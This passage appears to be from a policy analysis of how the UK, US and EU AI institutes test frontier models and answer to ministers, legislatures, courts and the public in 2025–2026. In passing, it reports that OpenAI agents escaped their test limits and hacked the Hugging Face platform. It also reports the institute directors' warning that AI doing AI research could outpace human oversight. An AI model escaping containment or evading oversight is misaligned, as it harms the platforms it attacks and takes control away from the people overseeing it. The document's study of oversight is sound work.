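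The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides whether each model has crossed it, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the process can catch his mistakes. The order does not list the commerce secretary, whose department contains the US centre, among the officials the director must consult about the determination.

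According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking but can refuse the review that follows. It is still uncertain which models the process will cover. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026), but Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the government would examine only the most advanced American models.

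The threshold can be public even if the tests are secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades US export rules have published limits, such as encryption key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified.

The NSA's threshold only determines which models the government asks to examine. The order does not define how much risk is too much in a model that has been examined.

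| | Who decides which models get closer scrutiny | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The institute and the developer, by agreement | The developer |
| European Union | Legislators, through the 10^25 presumption, which the Commission can update | The developer first, subject to challenge by the Commission |
| United States | The director of the NSA | The developer, unless the commerce secretary restricts the model |

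In none of the three does an elected body state in advance how much risk a released model may carry.

### What a published threshold can do

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), an expert body, uses a published threshold to judge whether the health service should pay for new treatments. It compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. For about two decades, NICE usually recommended medicines that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, wanted stronger reasons to recommend those that cost up to £30,000, and seldom recommended any that cost more.

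NICE chose those figures itself in its early years, without a vote in Parliament, and they have long had critics. In 2015 health economists at the University of York estimated that the health service could gain a QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. On that estimate, some of the medicines NICE approved took more health from other patients than they gave to the people treated with them. For most of this time, ministers could say that a refusal to approve a medicine was NICE's decision. This was depoliticization in the ordinary sense, because experts had chosen the value as well as applied it.

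Politicians took back control of NICE's threshold in December 2025. As part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices and tariffs, the British government agreed to raise the range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. It also proposed to give ministers the legal power to set the threshold. A medicine that costs an extra £16,000 per patient and adds half a QALY, or £32,000 per QALY, would have been above the old range but is inside the new one, although the evidence about the medicine has not changed.

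Because the threshold was public, critics could easily see the change, work out what it would cost and identify whom to blame. The arrangements for frontier AI lack this advantage, because a developer can loosen its own limit without any minister having to explain why. But the case does not show that politicians choose better thresholds than experts do, since the British government raised this one under pressure from the US government and the drug industry.

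An AI institute would also find a threshold harder to apply than NICE does. NICE can draw on clinical trials, some with thousands of patients, whereas the 1 per cent in the Mythos example is invented because nobody has a reliable figure. If ministers set a tolerance for cyberattacks now, the testers would have to guess such figures, and their guesses could decide the outcome. A political threshold would move some value judgements to ministers but leave others with the testers, who would need to publish their assumptions for anyone to check them.

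### Findings without verdicts

The institutes can reply to the second premise that they settle nothing, because they publish findings and leave the verdict to others. The strength of this reply depends on what developers and governments did after particular evaluations.

It fits the UK institute's work on Mythos well. Anthropic had already decided to withhold Mythos Preview when the April findings came out. In May the institute reported the stronger results for the newer version. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, relying on safeguards to keep users away from its hacking abilities. The institute's findings apparently did not prevent the release, and Anthropic itself judged the remaining risk acceptable.

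The American restrictions on Fable 5 are harder to reconcile with the reply. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter three days after the release. One of the letter's legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), was a rule that applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain the technology. Tests can help estimate that risk, but somebody had to decide it was unacceptable.

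In July members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, how this had happened. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When the members asked who had done the evaluation, he said such assessments were the job of the US centre.

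This does not show that the centre tested Fable 5 before the letter went out. If it did, and Lutnick acted on the result, this is the best evidence so far that an institute's work can settle a decision about a release. If it did not, Kessler answered a question about political influence by pointing to the experts, much as British ministers did during the pandemic, which would support the weaker charge that politicians use the institutes as cover. In either case his answer was boundary work, because it presented the decision as more scientific and less political. It was not very successful, since members of both parties went on to question how his bureau was working.

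The process that followed looked more like bargaining than applying a test result. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards. The department lifted more of the controls after about two and a half weeks of talks with the company.

On the same day, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. This was presumably OpenAI, since De Mooy describes a two-week restricted rollout of its GPT-5.6 around then. This fits the second premise, because a developer changed a release after the government had seen what the models could do. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor to switch off its models, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew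 his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. The developer therefore had good reason to agree to the request whatever the evaluation had found.

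## Who holds the institutes to account

The last premise of the charge is that insulating decisions from politics and presenting them as technical reduces public argument about them and makes politicians less answerable. Questions alone do not make anyone answerable. In July, for example, Kessler replied to Congress without telling members what the US centre had found about Fable 5 or whether the commerce secretary had followed its advice.

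### Bovens's model

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as bad publicity. Consequences need not follow every time, but they must be possible, so an official who publishes information that no forum could ever act on is transparent but not accountable.

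Each step depends on the ones before it. Rost thinks the whole sequence works for medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence before selling a device. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of injuries and faults. Advisory committees discuss the evidence in public, and the FDA can order changes to a label or withdraw a device.

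His contrasting case is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret, so the sequence fails at the explanation step. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not check the method, but it still required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. A forum can therefore set limits on a system it cannot fully examine, though it has little information on which to base them.

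In both cases a company answers to a public body. Critics of the institutes question whether the public body, and the minister above it, answer to anyone. The UK institute could explain all its tests to Parliament without the developer explaining to anyone why it decided to release the model.

### Ministers and Parliament in Britain

In Britain, the institute's staff formally answer to its directors, the directors to ministers, and ministers to Parliament. Ministers can also impose consequences, since they control the institute's task and its money.

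MPs have less power to hold the staff themselves to account. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants, including the institute's staff, should give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. An MP can ask what a model did in a test but is unlikely to hear whether the testers thought ministers should have acted on the result. The prime minister has more direct access to the staff's views. In *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), the government announced that Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, would split her time between the institute and Downing Street and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Parliament does not normally see such advice.

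Parliament nevertheless asked many questions in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked the Hugging Face platform. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what developers had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked why Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds AI research.

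On 13 October a second committee questioned three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded to that evidence and described how they work with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that those officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act.

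By Byrne's account, government officials conceded at a hearing, with the testers in the room, that ministers had a decision to make and had not made it. This counts against the premise that the government uses the institute's tests as cover, since the hearing was a good opportunity to do so.

A select committee can do little about an unsatisfactory answer. It can summon witnesses and publish a critical report, to which the government by custom replies within two months, but it cannot dismiss anyone or cut a budget. The Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes how Byrne's committee called for legislation in its November report. Ministers are free to reject that recommendation.

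Three occasions from that autumn give a mixed picture of whether ministers use the tests as cover:

- In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* also carried a Cabinet Office statement that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.
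- In October, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan cited the institute's tests of the latest models as part of keeping people safe. When journalists asked whether British safeguards were futile without the United States, he said Britain would go further than its allies if public safety required it (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).
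- On 30 November Burnham quoted the institute to MPs in order to raise the alarm.

Only the Cabinet Office statement fits the premise well, because the department answered a question about a model the institute could not see by pointing to one the institute had seen. Three cases provide very little evidence either way.

Other British forums add less accountability. Judges review whether a public body has used its powers lawfully, but the institute has no legal powers over developers for them to review. The National Audit Office examines whether departments spend money well and reports to Parliament, but the law forbids it to question the merits of a policy. It could therefore examine whether the institute's £360 million has bought good tests, but not whether Britain accepts too much risk. Members of the public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but its exemptions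 for national security and commercial interests would cover much of what a tester learns about an unreleased model.

All of these forums can hold somebody to account for the testing, but not for a model's release, because no British minister has the power to allow or forbid a release.

### The letter of 30 November 2026

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham on Sunday 29 November. The next afternoon he read passages from it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, and the government published it. This was his first appearance before the committee as prime minister.

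The directors' central claim was that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

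They worried about companies that use AI to build the next AI. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter, gives the figures behind this worry. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

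The danger can arise without full autonomy. Once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than the staff can check, a company has to let other AI systems do the checking. A fault that those systems miss can then affect the next model, which will help build and check its successor. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* adds, citing Politico, that signs of such a process may appear only after it has begun.

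The directors also said their own institute faces a problem because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An institute that tests models shortly before release would therefore learn about the risk late. Outsiders also often cannot check whether developers keep to the limits they set themselves.

According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own estimates. They also named things that could slow the trend, such as shortages of computing power and training data, or AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results.

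Burnham told the committee that he would set up and chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He proposed four principles for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will lead in 2027: people should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public good. He also wrote to the MPs that day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

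According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of the institute's independence than an open letter would be, because the person it warned had also decided that the public should read it.

### Expert advice as a political event

On 30 November a prime minister read Parliament a warning from a group of experts and announced that he would take charge of the issue personally. The experts apparently helped to bring the issue into politics, the opposite of what the theory of depoliticization would lead one to expect. In Hay's scheme, the issue moved towards government.

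The institute had previously kept further away from policy. In February 2025, Kyle said its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). When the institute published a report on trends in AI that December, the government stressed that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The report gave measurements, such as a rise in models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent. The 2026 letter gave a judgement about where things were heading and whether current safety methods would cope.

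It is less clear how much of the change the letter caused. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet. He called it "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown since July. But much had happened besides the letter. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Parliament had been holding hearings since October. The letter gave the prime minister an authoritative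 source to quote on an issue that was already political.

By chairing the committee himself, he made it harder to blame another minister later, although cabinet committees meet in private. He did not say how much risk Britain would accept. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, and the bill he promised to pass covers the cyber defences of hospitals, water companies and data centres. His main principle was that humans must always keep control of AI, which hardly anyone disputes. It does not address the contested question of how long to delay a useful model for a small reduction in the chance of losing control.

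Developers made the most concrete decisions that day. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve its successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive. No elected body had asked for the delay, and none could have stopped Anthropic from choosing a shorter one or none at all.

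The institute may soon take on a more political task. Downing Street announced that it would publish details of new international standards for discussion at the G20. According to Inc. Russia, the directors were also planning draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring models, disclosing automated research and managing risk. Writing a standard for managing risk requires deciding how much risk to allow. If ministers adopt the institute's draft without debating that decision, the charge of depoliticization will be stronger.

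### What Washington stopped publishing

In the United States, the sequence often fails at the explanation stage. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about the US centre (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter cites press reports that the centre was blocked from publishing its assessments of models and that it removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify both, as well as the loss of two directors in four months.

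Khanna made a narrower complaint about the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models, which reportedly no longer examined whether the models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required the centre to study this and to publish the results "as appropriate".

The halt was not complete. In July the US centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. There can be good reasons to withhold other findings, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. That reason does not apply well to findings about propaganda, because a list of questions on which a Chinese model follows the party line would be of little use to criminals.

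The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August was also still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported. Developers presumably know what the government asks of them, but voters and most members of Congress could not check whether the government was following its own framework. The benchmark used to decide which models qualify is also classified.

Here elected politicians kept the experts' work from the public, which fits the fourth premise only in part. Secrecy does reduce political contest and make politicians less answerable, but here it results from White House control, whereas the charge is that insulation from the White House causes these effects. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court relied on the idea that voters can hold a president responsible for officials he controls, but voters can do so only if they find out what those officials did.

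Congress has stronger tools than a British select committee. Its committees can issue subpoenas, which legally require a witness to appear or hand over documents, and Congress decides the centre's funding. Khanna's party was in the minority in August, so he could only ask for an answer by 1 September.

American courts offer little help. They can review an agency's final decisions, but a non-binding test report probably does not count as a final decision. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company in Anthropic's position would have had to rely largely on constitutional arguments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, can investigate the centre and publish recommendations, but cannot enforce them.

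The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of Congress and its oversight tools. They won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. As results came in, Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue.

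The poll is good evidence that AI has become an electoral issue, but weak evidence of concern about frontier risk, because it combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about electricity bills would count the same as one who feared an AI-designed virus. The promised investigations are similarly broad. Lau and colleagues list subjects including chip exports, data centres, surveillance, the White House's ties to industry and companies' disclosure of safety incidents. The US centre is not on the list, although questions about disclosure could easily lead to it.

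Committee chairs may also obstruct one another. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they want to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A caucus has no subpoena power, so its members would have to rely on companies' voluntary help, much as the institutes do.

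### The AI Office and its forums

The EU AI Office has the most forums to answer to, mainly because the Commission can use it to bind developers.

The European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, call its members and officials to hearings, and refuse to approve its accounts. Members of its working group on the AI Act have also used publicity, as when they complained about the Code of Practice. Parliament's strongest sanction is a motion of censure, which removes the whole Commission if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. In July 2025 a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission got only 175 votes. Parliament is unlikely to bring down the Commission over one language model, and it cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office.

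The Court of Justice, which includes a lower General Court, can annul a Commission decision against a developer and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company that the Commission fines or restricts has an automatic right to sue. Anyone else must normally show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, a test the court has applied strictly since the 1960s. Somebody who thinks the Office has let a dangerous model stay on the market would struggle to meet that test, and there might be no decision to challenge. The Office therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit for being too strict than for being too lenient.

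EU law gives citizens a right to request documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the AI Act adds its own duty of confidentiality. Applicants can challenge a refusal in court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The New York Times won a court challenge in May 2025, when the General Court found that the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not produce President Ursula von der Leyen's text messages with the head of the drug company Pfizer. The newspaper's journalist had requested the messages three years earlier. If a request for documents about AI took that long, developers would release many models before it was resolved.

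Under the AI Act, the Commission also selects a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but the Act does not require it to do either. If members of Parliament learned of an alert that the Commission had not acted on, they could ask the responsible commissioner why. That question is easier to press than whether the Office is doing a good job in general.

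The European Court of Auditors checks the Commission's spending and performance. In 2024 it criticised the coordination of EU and national investment in AI, a subject only loosely related to model testing. None of these forums has yet had much enforcement to examine.

### Where the chain breaks

The table shows where each forum's hold on the institutes first fails.

| Forum | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
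|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers or commissioners | Holds | Holds, though it is unclear how far the White House has replaced the department | Holds |
| Legislature | Consequences: committees can criticise but not compel | Explanation: reports and rules unpublished; subpoenas more likely from January 2027 | Consequences: Parliament can remove only the whole Commission |
| Courts | Explanation: almost no decisions to review | Explanation: almost no decisions to review | Holds for developers; mostly closed to others |
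| Auditors | Judgement: may not question policy aims | Consequences: can only recommend | Consequences: can only recommend |
| Public | Explanation: many results confidential | Explanation: publication partly halted | Explanation: commercial secrets and investigations exempt |

The top row is the strongest in all three places, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the experts have escaped political control. Accountability mostly breaks down between the politicians in charge and everyone else. These failures also need different remedies. Publishing more would help the public and Congress, but Byrne's committee already gets answers and lacks a way to act on them.

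### Salience and the claim of a shield

If AI stays in the news, the institutes may become more accountable without any change of principle. In *Explaining the Accountability of Independent Agencies* (2011), the political scientist Christel Koop studied 103 independent agencies in the Netherlands. She found that politicians wrote more duties to report and inform into the statutes of agencies that dealt with more politically salient issues, meaning ones that parties and voters cared about.

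The finding applies only loosely to the institutes. Koop measured formal duties, and neither the UK institute nor the US centre has a statute that could contain them. In Britain, questioning grew in 2026 but formal duties did not, and questioning can fade as quickly as it grew. Her result does suggest that a law written now would contain more reporting duties than one written in 2024, when the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing and few voters were thinking about it.

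In Washington, the government seems to have published less as the public paid more attention to AI. The reports of blocked assessments and the unpublished framework both date from a summer when AI incidents were constantly in the news. A government that expects voters to care about a finding has more reason to control it. Burnham published his experts' warning when it supported the international agreement he wanted, while American officials reportedly held back theirs. In both countries, politicians decided what the public would learn, and a prime minister who found the next letter inconvenient could choose not to publish it.

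One reply to critics who call the institutes a shield for politicians and companies is that legislators would otherwise depend on developers' word. At the October hearing in the Commons, for example, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", and Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said of his company's released models that "we think they are safe" (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). Both statements may be true, but MPs cannot check them without someone who has tested the models and does not work for their developers.

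However, the reply is only partly right. MPs also heard from former employees, who have inside knowledge and do not need anyone's permission to test a model. Society for Computers and Law notes, though, that contracts and money can discourage them from speaking. The institute also relies partly on what developers tell it, as it did for the figures on automated research in its November letter. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, the day before the date on the letter, so he was also hearing from the developers directly.

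The fair comparison is with a Britain that had no institute, and it is hard to see how ministers there would have answered for more. Burnham could still have spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, and the cyberattack would still have happened. But he would have had to take the developers' account of their own safety methods largely on trust, and MPs would have had no government testers to question in October.

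## What the renamings of 2025 and 2026 changed

Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, politicians renamed the British institute once and the American one twice. The international network of such institutes also took a new name. None of these changes required legislation, so they are a good test of who controls the institutes. Only some of the renamings came with new work.

### Britain replaces safety with security

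Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The House of Commons was in recess. On 24 February, its first day back, he issued a written statement, which MPs cannot question on the spot. He needed no legislation because ministers had created the institute without any.

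The institute would now concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the department wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A few paragraphs later, Kyle said its work "won't change".

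Both claims could be true only if the institute had never worked on bias. When Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). Its founding paper listed bias among the effects on society to test for, and in February 2024 it published early findings that some models gave biased results. So it had done some work on bias, though probably not much. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

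Kyle described the change in two ways on the same day. In the written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", suggesting that only the name had changed. But in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take the lead in testing models from any country. That instruction was a ministerial decision, which MPs can ask him to defend.

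Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department dealt with bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. The challenge supports people developing ways to reduce bias, which is different from testing a frontier model for bias before its release. Kyle named nobody who would do such testing.

The institute's published work changed less than its remit. Its long-running cyber tests and its research on loss of control continued under the new name. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, which goes beyond the usual meaning of security. The institute's trends report of December 2025 still covered some effects on society, including AI's power to persuade and people's use of chatbots for emotional support. The clearest loss was work on bias. The main addition was a criminal misuse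 team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

"Won't change" was therefore roughly true of most of the testing, but not of the remit, which kept persuasion and dropped bias. Both are effects on society, and no measurement could have settled which one to keep.

The institute also gained closer ties to defence and intelligence bodies, including the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, took this as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models. She welcomed the prospect of the institute studying the risks, such as an adversary extracting sensitive data from a model. But she warned that superficial checks in the name of security could clear these systems before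 they were ready, and she wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

She had reason to raise the point, because on the day of the renaming the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, but the minister in charge of testing Anthropic's models now also wanted the company's help with economic growth.

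The exclusion of freedom of speech is strange, because the institute's founding paper had not made it an area of testing. Kyle may have had the US government in mind. Three days earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had said that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Many American conservatives regard official work on misinformation as censorship. Kyle did not give this as a reason, so this is a guess.

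### The United States drops the word too

Voters in the United States had some warning, because the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the platform's complaint that the order imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but the institute that had grown out of it stayed open. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made the change by departmental decision and did not need Congress's approval.

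The Commerce Department presented the renaming as a break with the past. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". It wrote that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence promised that the centre would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

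Part of the centre's remit is openly commercial. The centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, and looks for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The body that tests American models for dangers therefore also has to oppose foreign rules on the companies that make them.

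The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is to concentrate its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This choice is partly a value judgment, even though it sounds scientific, because it depends on how much proof officials should demand before they spend money on a danger. In June 2025 it was much harder to demonstrate that a model would escape its operators' control than that it could help a hacker. Officials who worried more about missing a catastrophe than about wasting effort would have named loss of control anyway, as Peter Kyle did in Britain.

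By March 2026 the centre's chief of staff was describing five areas of focus: adoption of AI in the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Only secure deployment comes close to what the institute was set up to do under Biden.

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their testing agreements with the centre, although it renegotiated them to match Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

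NIST also had a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that had advised on AI safety standards since 2024. It had grown from about 200 members to about 280. In late May 2026, NIST removed "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and changed its scope to innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that existing members would have to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It adds that NIST had shared no public record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can hardly tell what the new scope replaced.

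One of the consortium's six new task groups has "bias effects" in its title. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the group works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that analysts can use language models. In this group, at least, NIST kept bias as a subject by treating it as a defect in a tool for intelligence analysts. Another group studies AI's risks and impacts more broadly, so the consortium still does some work on safety, though the word itself has largely disappeared.

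The international network chose the blandest new name. Governments launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By early 2026, and apparently in December 2025, it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST lists a publication under the new name on key practices and open questions in measurement. Two of the network's leading members had already dropped "safety" from their own names before the network changed its name. The members could all agree to measure AI without committing to a view on how dangerous it was.

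### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in reports, letters and other documents that are not statutes. Trump disliked the old term because, he said, the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

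Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds people at almost everything. The order gives the term the same meaning that AI already has in federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The federal term therefore includes spam filters, and an official who wants to warn about superintelligence in the older sense no longer has a separate word for it.

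NIST quickly retitled its main page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence*. The page still carries its original 2017 creation date and was last modified the day after the order. That autumn the US centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order required only a change from "AI" to "SI", which would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also put innovation before standards.

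The centre's tasks stayed almost the same. The remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begins with the same sentence that Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* gives for the centre under its previous name, except that "SI" replaces "AI". Under the new name, the centre has issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents while a model is still in training or evaluation, which was a pressing subject after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July. The centre has therefore continued to publish other material despite the halt in publishing model assessments.

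Other agencies made similar changes. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA reported that the office got a new logo and web address, while its programmes were to "continue uninterrupted".

| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 | US, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided, and how | Technology secretary, by announcement and written statement | Commerce secretary, by announcement | The administration, under Executive Order 14434 |
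| Remit | Bias dropped, crime added, loss of control kept | "Demonstrable" security risks, rivalry with China, opposition to foreign regulation | The same, with "SI" for "AI" |
| Partners | Closer ties with defence, intelligence and the Home Office | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed on new terms; defence and intelligence agencies named | Little change |
| Staff | Chair stayed; new criminal misuse team | First director had left in February 2025 | Acting director stayed |
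| Published work | Cyber tests continued; bias no longer a focus | More evaluations of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 | Guidance on incidents |

### The Super Intelligence Force

The president made a more important change on 4 October, five days after the order, when he announced the Super Intelligence Force. The centre may now be reporting to it informally. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. According to Hindustan Times, the other three members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

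None of the four runs the Commerce Department or NIST, where the testers work. Ferguson's inclusion would have looked odd before *Trump v. Slaughter*, but the president can now dismiss him as easily as he can the other three.

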